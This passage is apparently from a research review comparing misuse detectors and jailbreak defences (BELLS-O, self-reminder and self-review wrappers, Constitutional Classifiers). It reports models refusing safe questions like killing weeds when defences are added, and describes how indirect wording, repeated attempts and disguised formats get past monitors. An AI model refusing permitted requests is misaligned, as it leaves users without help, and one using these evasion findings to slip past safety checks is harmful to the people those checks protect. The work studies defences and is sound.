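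A model can also fail to refuse a harmful request whose meaning it can identify. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) describes tests with harmful requests in an informal spelling of Arabic. One model could identify the meaning of 78.5% of them but refused only 4%, although it refused 94% of the same requests in Arabic script. A separate check that first worked out the meaning could in principle catch many of these requests. It would prevent less harm than the percentages suggest, because only 548 of the study's 12,000 replies were harmful and on topic, and only about a fifth of those contained specific, usable content.

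### What BELLS-O measures

Waibl and colleagues designed BELLS-O for developers choosing a detector. They measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, time to judge a prompt, and price. The first version, from June 2026, covered 28 systems, and the November revision covers 33 from 17 developers.

The benchmark separates content moderation, where the harmful request or answer is undisguised, from jailbreak detection. The set for input checks has 1,400 prompts, with 100 for each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless ones. People wrote some of the prompts for the benchmark, some come from older datasets, and a language model generated the rest. The set for output checks has 1,300 pairs of requests and model-generated answers. Waibl and colleagues ran the content-moderation tests five times and got nearly the same results each time.

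General models again received a very short instruction to classify the text as harmful or not and reply with a single digit. Waibl and colleagues had tried two longer versions on four models. GPT-5.2 judged 93.9% of the prompts correctly with the short instruction, 86.1% with a longer one about usage policies, and 89.8% when it also listed the harm categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% with the short instruction to 84.5% with either longer one. Waibl and colleagues used the short instruction for every model, so the Claude results on content moderation understate the accuracy a developer could get. They also turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, because it would have made the general models slower and more expensive.

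Rewording a prompted judge's instruction can change a model's accuracy by eight or ten points, and the wording that works best for one model may work poorly for another.

### Plainly harmful requests

On content moderation, the best guard models and the best general models perform about equally well. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, had the highest detection rate on prompts, at 94.9%. Two general models scored close enough to it that the difference could be due to chance. The table shows these three models and some others.

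| Detector for prompts | Type | Detection rate | False positives | Time per prompt | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
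| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 s | $0.11 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

Detection rates vary far more within each type than between the types. One guard model catches 95% of harmful prompts, for example, while another catches 18%. The rates also depend on settings. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", and the table counts that label as harmful. Counting it as harmless would lower Qwen3Guard's detection rate to 82.3%.

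In 2025, a general model asked a plain question was clearly better than the specialised products tested in BELLS. That advantage has disappeared for requests of this kind, at least against the best guard models. But BELLS did not test the best guard models of its time, so part of the change comes from comparing the general model with stronger competitors.

Several models were much better at judging answers than prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 92.1% of the harmful answers and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%. These results may overstate the advantage of output checks, because the test answers were unusually blatant. Waibl and colleagues got them from a model without safety training, which was instructed to be as harmful as possible. A real answer that gets past a model's refusal training may contain warnings and omissions that make it harder to classify.

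The harmless prompts were also easy, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. They used only 300 of these prompts, so a detector that flags none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. In the earlier example of a service with little misuse, the rate would have to be less than a hundredth of that for half the flags to be right. BELLS-O can therefore rule out very bad detectors for such a service, but it cannot identify one that is good enough.

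Guard models were faster than general models on content moderation, with a median time per prompt about a fifth as long. Part of this gap comes from how Waibl and colleagues measured it. They ran most guard models on their own hardware and timed only the computation, but they called general models on the companies' servers and included network time. Among systems reached over the network, guard models were still about three times as fast. Most of them took between 0.21 and 0.34 seconds, while the general models' median was just under a second. Users would notice that delay if they had to wait for the verdict before the answer began.

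The price comparison is less clear. In an earlier abstract, Waibl and colleagues described the leading guard models as about ten times cheaper than general ones. In the November revision, they say the price depends more on how a developer runs the model. Checking prompts one at a time with Qwen3Guard on a rented graphics processor costs $0.13 per 1,000 prompts, twice as much as using gpt-oss-120b through a commercial provider. Processing prompts in large batches on a cheaper processor cuts Qwen3Guard's cost to less than half a cent per 1,000, and GPT-5.2 costs over a hundred times as much as that. Only a service with heavy traffic can fill such batches, and batching adds delay because each prompt waits for the rest of its batch.

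### Jailbreaks

To test jailbreak detection, Waibl and colleagues used 13 techniques to turn 720 of their direct prompts into 6,406 disguised ones. They added three further collections and tested 14 general models and five dedicated detectors on about 19,000 prompts in total. Some of the prompts were harmless requests in the form of a jailbreak, which were used to calculate the false-positive rate.

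The dedicated detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, so it distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless requests. GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of 90.5% and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. The general models also had a higher median detection rate than the dedicated detectors in three of the four collections. As in 2025, the dedicated detectors seemed to respond to the form of an attack, and the general models to what the user was asking for.

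The 50.4% is the median of only five detectors, so it is the result for the middle one, LLM Guard, and should not be read as an estimate for products of this kind in general. One of the three collections with harmless prompts contains 836 variants of a single sentence, and it counts for a third of each detector's average.

How much these false positives matter is also debatable. Few people with innocent purposes write in the form of a jailbreak, so a detector that flags the form might seldom bother them. PIGuard, an open detector for prompt injections, flagged 58.5% of the harmless requests in jailbreak form but only 0.3% of the harmless texts in two prompt-injection test sets. PIGuard and Lakera Guard also detected the injections themselves better than every general model did. But fiction writers and people who work with structured text sometimes write prompts that look like attacks. GPT-5.2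 flagged none of the harmless requests written with some jailbreak techniques, but 48% of those written with a technique that presents the request as structured data. How often either type of detector would inconvenience real users depends on how common such prompts are in a service's traffic, which a benchmark cannot measure.

A more serious gap is that Waibl and colleagues tested each specialised system only on the task its developer built it for, so they did not test Qwen3Guard or the other leading guard models on jailbreaks. The results therefore show that general models do better than five detectors of attack patterns, but not whether they do better than a good guard model.

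No type of detector performed well against every technique. The median detection rate against one of the 13 techniques was 11.6%, and 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful prompts that used it. BELLS-O does not test whether a protected model would understand and answer these prompts.

### Newer models and missing verdicts

Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models on jailbreaks and found that the newer or larger model usually raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more jailbreaks. Its false-positive rate was lower in five of the six pairs, and in three of those five its detection rate was lower too. Mariaccia and colleagues had concluded that general capability is what makes a model good at detecting misuse, which implies that newer and larger models should catch more.

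| Newer or larger model | Compared with | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.7% against 76.6% | 14.4% against 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 86.4% against 90.5% | 12.5% against 15.9% |
| Ministral 14B | Ministral 3B | 68.3% against 74.4% | 9.7% against 29.3% |

A model can flag less of everything without getting better at telling harmful from harmless content. GPT-5.4's detection and false positive rates fell by about the same number of points, which may only mean that it needs more evidence before it outputs a 1. The larger Ministral's detection rate fell six points while its false positive rate fell almost 20, which is an improvement for most purposes. Because each model answers only yes or no, the benchmark gives one pair of rates per model and cannot show how the model would perform at a different threshold. The newest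 general model in the comparison, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, so the pattern may not hold for later models.

The exception among the six pairs was gpt-oss-120b, which detected far more than the smaller gpt-oss-20b, 88.2% against 67.3%. Part of that difference arises because prompted judges don't always give a verdict. The smaller model gave no usable verdict on about a quarter of the jailbreak and prompt-injection texts, mostly because it refused to deal with the text. Waibl and colleagues left these cases out of the smaller model's rates. If they had counted refusals as flags, the gap in detection would have shrunk from 18.5 points to 11.1 on the prompts that both models judged. In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues had left out Meta's Llama models entirely because those models failed to answer the question more than half of the time. A developer who builds a prompted judge has to decide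 whether to block a text or let it through when the judge gives no verdict.

The Claude models had a related problem, because Anthropic runs its own safety classifiers on requests to them. When Waibl and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for verdicts, the classifiers stopped almost 4,000 of the roughly 21,000 requests, and the researchers counted each stop as a flag. Without the stops, the model's false-positive rate on harmless requests shaped like jailbreaks would have been 3.5% instead of 14.4%. The published 14.4% therefore describes Claude together with Anthropic's classifiers, which is also what a customer using Claude as a judge would get.

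### How a test can favour one model

In Waibl and colleagues' first run, Ministral 3B, one of the smallest general models, detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and came first by a wide margin. Ministral is made by the company Mistral, and a modified Mistral model had generated the synthetic part of the test. The researchers suspected a fingerprint, a statistical regularity in the generator's writing that a related model can detect. Ministral might have been recognising the style of the harmful prompts as well as their content.

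To remove the fingerprint, they trained an unrelated model to rewrite Mistral's text in a more human style, and used it on the 380 synthetic harmful prompts. Ministral's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, while no other system's rate changed much. The drop corresponds to about 33 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. Only the 380 synthetic prompts were rewritten, so Ministral stopped detecting roughly 9% of them.

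In the revised test, models from the Mistral family no longer have an unusual advantage on the synthetic prompts. But the answers in the output test all come from the same generator, with no human-written answers for comparison. Waibl and colleagues had a different model rewrite these answers and assume that this worked as well as the revision of the prompts. Ministral 3B has the highest detection rate on the output test too, at 96.1%, so some caution about that result is reasonable.

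The Claude models may also have benefited because Claude Haiku 4.5 helped select which synthetic prompts to keep. It detected 77.4% of these prompts but 57.8% of the others, by far the largest difference of any system, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second largest. Waibl and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the selection favoured prompts that Claude models detect easily. BELLS had a similar weakness, since GPT-4 gave the prompts their initial labels and then ranked first. Two human experts reviewed the labels of the harmful and borderline prompts, but Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may still have had a slight advantage.

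### What a fixed list of prompts leaves out

A fixed list of prompts does not show which ones the protected model would have answered. Karne measured how much this matters for six monitors besides Latent Guard, including the leading guard model from BELLS-O. The table gives results for the indirectly worded requests, with every monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The last column covers 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

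| Monitor | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, which are the only ones where a monitor was needed. Two automated graders agreed that Gemma had given at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests.

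Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O. On Karne's requests, it flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 89% of the direct ones, but only 40% of the indirect ones. The two results are compatible because Waibl and colleagues accepted a prompt into BELLS-O only if its harmful intent was clearly visible. This rule makes the labels reliable, but it also fills the benchmark with the requests that models and monitors recognise most easily. No attacker had adapted Karne's requests to the monitors, so the weakness on indirect requests appears even without a skilled opponent.

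Combining monitors helped little. No pair caught more than the best single monitor when either monitor could raise a flag and the total false-positive rate was held at 1%. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives further evidence of shared misses. Each of the three models tested answered between 366 and 568 persuasively worded harmful requests that both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 had let through.

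Karne also found that training can reduce the problem. Qwen3Guard's detection rate on the answered requests rose from 24% to 89% after additional training on requests in all three wordings and on harmless requests that varied in the same way. Giving a general model a plain instruction doesn't provide this fix, although a better instruction might help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which had the fewest misses of the monitors in the table, is also the closest to a prompted judge because it reasons about a written policy.

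A large number of prompts can also make results look more precise than they are. One collection in BELLS-O contains 8,233 harmful jailbreaks, but they are all variations on ten requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate that this makes the variance of the results about 53 times what it would be with unrelated prompts, which would make the collection about as informative as 155 independent prompts.

The results also go out of date. Some public test sets become too easy to separate the leading models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry lists that set of 400 harmful requests as saturated, based on tests that put the requests to models directly. Detectors can also change without notice. Between two runs about six months apart, GPT-5.2's detection rate on direct prompts fell by 4.3 points, although Waibl and colleagues had specified the same version of the model. They could not identify the reason.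 Over the same period, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because of an update. A developer who relies on an outside detector therefore has to retest it from time to time.

Neither benchmark is an adaptive test. BELLS contains 60 harmful prompts that an attacking model refined, but it did so before the test and not against the detectors being tested. Waibl and colleagues left out attacks optimised against a particular model because a prompt that defeats one model may not work on another. They also left out multi-turn conversations and real traffic.

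## Experiments with added instructions and self-review under repeated attack

BELLS and BELLS-O measured how well detectors recognise misuse on a fixed list of prompts. They did not test whether a wrapper made only of added instructions and one extra question to an existing model would stop a user who keeps trying. In November 2026, Bayoumi and colleagues published a test of such a wrapper on two small open models, using fixed prompts and then an automated attacker that had ten attempts at each harmful goal. The wrapper made both models harder to misuse, but the attacker still reached 45% of the goals on one model and 12% on the other.

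Researchers had proposed every part of this wrapper by early 2024, mostly on the strength of tests with fixed examples.

### What the original papers claimed

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced the self-reminder in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They placed the user's message between two short instructions, each telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not produce harmful or misleading content. They tested this on 580 prompts, made by combining 58 public jailbreaks with 10 harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT and from 20% to under 5% on GPT-4. On Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, it fell only from 87% to 70%. Xie and colleagues had expected this smaller drop, since a reminder can only help a model that has already learned the relevant values.

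They also wrote two attacks specifically to counter the reminder, and it generally still worked against them. But nobody revised those attacks after seeing them fail. In another of their tests, a multi-step attack meant to extract email addresses succeeded 80% of the time with the reminder and 93% without it.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, studied jailbreaks in which a program searches for a string of text that stops the model from refusing. Such strings usually look like gibberish, so a likelihood filter can find them. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes

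average surprise = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The filter blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. It caught almost every optimised string, but it also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, depending on the version. Jain and colleagues considered that too many for a filter used alone.

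Their other defence was paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the user's message so that the string disappears. On Vicuna, this cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without the string. On Alpaca, another open model, the rate fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests even without the string. Paraphrasing keeps the request itself, so it should do little against a jailbreak in ordinary language. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%.

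Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) made the boldest claim in *LLM Self Defense*, that self-review reduced attack success to "virtually 0". They gave a model's answer to a new instance of the same model and asked whether it contained harmful content. Their evidence was a detection rate of 98% on 50 harmful answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For Llama 2, they had picked explicitly harmful answers by hand, and no attacker tried to produce answers that the review would miss. Llama 2 also wrongly flagged 42% of its harmless answers when the question came before the text, but 9% when it came after. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) supports self-review with tests on attacked prompts, but acknowledges that the check itself can be attacked.

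Spotlighting is instead meant to help models distinguish a user's instructions from instructions hidden in a document. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested several versions, the simplest of which puts markers at the start and end of the document. On GPT-3.5, this roughly halved the success rate of hidden instructions, from around 60%. They nevertheless advised against it because versions that alter the whole document worked much better and an attacker who knew the markers could get around them.

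Bayoumi and colleagues use the simple version with markers. This version suits jailbreaking less well than prompt injection because, in a jailbreak, the attacker writes the entire message and the model has to answer text that it is supposed to treat only as data.

### The wrapper and the attacker

The wrapper adds markers and a closing safety reminder to every request. The same model then reviews its own answer in a fresh context without the attacker's message and gives a one-word verdict. If the model labels the answer harmful, the wrapper replaces it with a refusal.

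The fresh context may also make the reviewer stricter, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often judge their own actions more leniently within the same conversation.

The two protected models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. The harmful goals were 300 behaviours from HarmBench. Bayoumi and colleagues had first tried two other benchmarks, but the unprotected models refused almost everything in them, so a defence could have improved the results very little.

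In the static test, each model received one fixed prompt per goal. In the adaptive test, a third small model, Mistral-7B, wrote its own prompts for the same goals. It could read each reply and revise its prompt, making up to ten attempts, but was not told which defence was in use. A classifier published with HarmBench, which played no part in the defence, graded the answers in both tests. The attack on a goal ended at the first success.

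### Ten attempts instead of one

The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Full wrapper | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Every attack success rate rose when the attacker had more attempts, even on the unprotected models, so a more useful comparison is the proportion of successful attacks each defence eliminated. On Qwen, the full wrapper cut attack success by 71% in the static test but by only 39% in the adaptive one. On Llama, it cut attack success by 82% in the static test and 75% in the adaptive one. The static test greatly overstated the wrapper's benefit on Qwen but only slightly overstated it on Llama, although the adaptive attacker still reached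 almost three times as many goals on Llama as the fixed prompts did.

In the static test on Llama, fixed prompts succeeded on 24 goals with the self-reminder alone and 21 with spotlighting alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 49 goals with the self-reminder and 94 with spotlighting. A developer who relied on the static results might well have chosen spotlighting, the weaker defense against the adaptive attacker.

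Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker with several attempts can argue the model out of treating a message as data, whereas a plain statement of a safety obligation gives the attacker less to argue against. They did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the Qwen results very well, since the attacker reached slightly fewer goals there with spotlighting than with the self-reminder, though the difference could be chance.

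Bayoumi and colleagues put only the strongest defences through the adaptive test. On fixed prompts, they had also tried paraphrasing and four instructions or text changes borrowed from work on prompt injection. On Qwen, paraphrasing made little difference, and three of the four borrowed methods had no effect or a slightly negative one. The researchers describe most of the borrowed methods as useless against jailbreaks. On Llama, however, all four reduced attack success by at least five percentage points, and paraphrasing reduced it by eight. Almost any change may have been enough to disrupt Llama's harmful answers to these prompts.

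An adaptive attacker benefits from both the extra attempts and the information in the replies. To separate these effects, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen for 100 goals, but told the attacker only that each attempt had failed, without showing it the replies.

| Test on 100 goals, Qwen | No defence | Full wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
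| Ten attempts, replies shown | 72 | 48 |

Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. Letting the attacker see the replies added two goals without a defence and seven with the wrapper, and neither difference was statistically significant. Making refusals vaguer would therefore do little against this attacker, while limiting the number of attempts might do more. However, Mistral-7B is a weak attacker, and a skilled person or a stronger model could probably learn more from a refusal.

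Even repeating a harmful request unchanged can eventually get a harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to the older Llama 2-7B, which gave no harmful answers when each was tried once. When they sent the same requests 100 times each, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to another model that graded the answers on how specific and convincing they were.

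Attacks that defeated one system also rarely worked on another. When Bayoumi and colleagues took the prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed them against Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked. Replaying a fixed list of such prompts is therefore a poor substitute for having an attacker target the system under test.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that many published defences have failed in this way once attackers could adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a comparable gap for prompt injection, where the average attack success rate across several defences on a small Qwen model rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacks became adaptive. The adaptive figure comes from 40 vulnerable cases and the static one from 420, so the choice of cases may explain part of the increase.

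### Why ten attempts reached 45% and not 64%

If each attempt against the full wrapper on Qwen had the same independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would reach

1 − (1 − 0.097)¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64% of the goals. The attacker reached 45%. The likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. Suppose that half of the goals are out of reach and that each attempt at the other half succeeds 19.4% of the time. One attempt per goal then succeeds 9.7% of the time on average, but ten attempts reach only 44% of the goals. The later attempts are mostly spent on goals that no attempt will reach.

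Similar attempts could have much the same effect, because an attacker that keeps revising one poor idea gains little from each new try. But a repeat of the experiment also suggests that some goals are harder than others. When Bayoumi and colleagues reran the attack with a new random seed, it again succeeded on 72 of the 100 goals without a defence and 48 with the wrapper, and the outcome changed for about a quarter of the individual goals. If all goals had been equally hard, the outcome would have changed for 40% of them without a defence and 50% with the wrapper.

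Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a general formula. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After a large number N of independent attempts at each goal, the share of goals that the attacker has reached is then approximately

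1 − C · N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the shape of the distribution. A small α means that many goals are very hard, so success grows slowly. Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

A beta distribution can also fit the 9.7% and 45% measured on Qwen. Under that fit, 100 attempts would reach about 80% of the goals, compared with 50% under the earlier assumption that half are out of reach. Ten attempts per goal are too few to tell which estimate is more accurate. The difference matters because an attacker with a script can easily make 100 attempts if the service allows it.

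The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the method that did worse with one attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

### Why checking the answer added more than a second instruction

In the static test, Bayoumi and colleagues kept the answers that the review had blocked, so they could calculate how many attacks would have succeeded without the review. On Qwen, 20.3% of attacks succeeded with spotlighting alone. Adding the reminder would have lowered this to 18.3%, and adding the review as well lowered it to 9.7%. On Llama, the corresponding figures were 7.0%, 6.0% and 4.0%.

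A message that gets the model to ignore one safety instruction may well get it to ignore another. The review does not have this weakness, but an attacker can still try to get an answer in a form that the reviewer doesn't recognise as harmful.

Bayoumi and colleagues also point out that, of the goals the attacker reached on Qwen despite spotlighting, it also reached 73% despite the self-reminder. That overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attacker reached 60% of all goals despite the self-reminder, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 60%. Some of the rest may only reflect that certain goals are easy to reach whatever the defence.

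The review's contribution is more surprising because it missed more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On Qwen, 55 of the 300 fixed prompts would have succeeded without the review, which stopped 26 of them. On Llama, it stopped 6 of 18. Phute and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 98%, but on openly harmful answers. The answers here came from models that had just agreed to write them, and a model that fails to detect harm in a request may also miss it in its own answer. A stronger reviewer would probably catch more. GPT-5.2 caught 95% of harmful answers in BELLS-O, although those were unusually blatant.

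These calculations cover only fixed prompts. Nobody ran the adaptive attacker against the two instructions without the review, so the review's exact value under repeated attack is unknown. On Qwen, the share of goals the attacker reached was 11.7 percentage points lower with the full wrapper than with the best single instruction, a statistically significant difference. On Llama, the share was 4.7 points lower with the full wrapper than with the self-reminder alone, which could be due to chance. For a model like Llama, the evidence does not yet show that adding the other parts to a simple reminder helps.

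The earlier version of the wrapper had no review. It relied on a risk gate, a classifier that chose which prompts to harden by paraphrasing and marking them. The gate cleared 116 harmful prompts, which made up 39% of the total but 73% of the successful attacks. A cleared prompt was therefore over four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one.

With the gate, 26.3% of attacks succeeded on Qwen and 14.7% on Llama. Marking every message gave lower rates of 20.3% and 7.0%. The prompts that the gate cleared had no protection, and they may also have been unusually dangerous. Karne's results suggest that requests a classifier labels harmless are often ones the protected model also treats as harmless. If so, a gate removes the defence from the requests that the model is least likely to refuse by itself. A more sensitive classifier would have cleared fewer of these requests, but it would also have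 applied the hardening to more harmless ones, which the gate was meant to avoid.

### What the wrapper did to harmless questions

The safe questions in XSTest include how to kill weeds in a garden and where to buy a can of coke. Another 200 questions use similar wording but ask for something harmful, so that the test can also identify a model that answers everything.

There was evidence from the start that added instructions make models refuse more safe questions. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, found that a safety instruction raised full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6% on a small Mistral model. On Llama 2, the developer's original instructions raised the rate from 14% to 38%. Xie and colleagues had not seen this increase because they looked for side effects on tasks such as translation and summarising, where a model has little reason to refuse.

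Bayoumi and colleagues found the following refusal rates.

| Defence | Safe questions, Qwen | Safe questions, Llama | Harmful questions, Qwen | Harmful questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.0% | 88.5% | 96.5% |
| Self-reminder | 10.8% | 22.8% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| Spotlighting | 12.4% | 13.6% | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| Full wrapper | 19.6% | 25.6% | 90.0% | 98.0% |

On XSTest, the full wrapper doubled false refusals on Qwen and more than tripled them on Llama. Refusals of harmful questions rose by 1.5 percentage points on each model, a difference that could be due to chance. The models already refused most of these questions, so there was little room for improvement. The wrapper helps against jailbreaks, which XSTest does not contain.

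Bayoumi and colleagues attribute most of the false refusals to the added instructions, because the review caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. But without any protection, Qwen already refused 24 of the safe questions and Llama refused 20. If these are subtracted, the instructions account for about 40 of the 44 extra refusals on Llama, but only about 9 of the 25 on Qwen, where the review was the larger cause. On Llama, the self-reminder was the main cause, producing 37 extra refusals when used alone.

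They also calculate how much each defence lowered adaptive attack success for every percentage point of false refusal it added. On Qwen, the reduction was 11.7 percentage points for the self-reminder, 6.3 for spotlighting and 2.9 for the full wrapper. The self-reminder figure is very uncertain because it depends on just three extra refusals. On Llama, the figures were 2.1, 2.9 and 2.0 respectively, which puts spotlighting first. A developer would have to measure both attack success and false refusals on the model it uses, preferably with harmless requests from its own users, who ask far fewer questions of the kind tested here.

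### Small models, one judge and ten attempts

Both protected models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current leading models. A stronger model might follow the safety instructions more reliably and review its answers better. It would also face stronger attackers than Mistral-7B. The experiment with hidden replies covered only Qwen and 100 goals.

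A single classifier graded all the answers, and its errors may have affected the adaptive results more than the static ones. If it wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as successes, this adds at most one percentage point to the attack success rate when there is one attempt per goal. Ten attempts could produce a false success on up to 9.6% of the goals that the attacker never reached. The true effect is probably smaller, because most failed attempts end in a plain refusal, which a classifier should seldom mistake for a harmful answer.

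Bayoumi and colleagues argue that comparisons between defences remain sound because the same classifier graded them all. This holds only if the classifier makes similar mistakes with each defence. Nguyen and colleagues show how much results can depend on the grading method. They graded eight attack methods in three ways. One attack ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, at 2.7%, when a model graded how specific and convincing the answer was. Many of its supposed successes only translated the request without answering it.

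Grading also complicates a recent result for the self-reminder. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tried 20 fixed prompts once each on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Bayoumi and colleagues used, and found that a reminder cut attack success from 45% to 5%. But their grading program searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it counted many refusals with curly ones as successful attacks. The program also made Llama-3.1-8B look far less safe than its predecessor, a difference that disappeared when a language model graded the answers. Niloy and Rahaman therefore call their defence results provisional.

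The tests allowed only ten attempts, so the adaptive attack success rates are lower bounds for an attacker who keeps trying. Bayoumi and colleagues ran the eight adaptive tests in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, so a developer who plans to rely on such a wrapper can repeat the experiment on its own model and allow more attempts.

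## Trained classifier stages tested by paid attackers

The attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment was a small model with ten attempts at each goal. Anthropic ran a harder test of its own safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers, by paying people to attack them in trials of hundreds of thousands of queries each. These classifiers are guard models trained from written rules about what users may and may not get. The attackers found few serious vulnerabilities, and the fewest per query in the newest system, but the numbers are too small to show that this system is the strongest.

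### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sorts topics into harmful and harmless. In the version for chemical weapons, producing a restricted chemical is harmful and high-school chemistry is harmless. Phishing scams and counterfeit money also count as harmless, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons.

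A language model trained to help with any request then writes questions and answers on each topic. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and putting them into the style of known jailbreaks. The labels come from the rules. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

Adding examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%, compared with training on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text alone. This is probably because a classifier that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, which makes it miss attacks.

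Sharma and colleagues fine-tune two language models on the examples. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the protected model writes it and gives a score after every token, which estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer midway. It can't take back what the user has already seen, and the training reflects this. If z_t is the classifier's raw output at token t, its prediction there is

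p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t))

with σ as in the formula for an activation probe. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training, so the prediction gradually changes from the current score to the highest score so far. Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

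The output classifier can stop an answer after the user has already seen harmful text. In a test on 10,000 answers to synthetic jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7%. The researchers then cut off each answer that the output classifier had blocked at the point where a user would have stopped seeing text. A language model judged that 117 of these fragments, or 1.17% of all attempts, contained harmful information.

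### Two versions of the first system

The best-known figures for the first system are from two versions. Paid attackers tested a prototype that was too strict to deploy. The low refusal rate comes from a later version, which was tested only with synthetic attacks in the paper.

The prototype covered all CBRN weapons and protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, through the company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is the cautious, lower end of that range.

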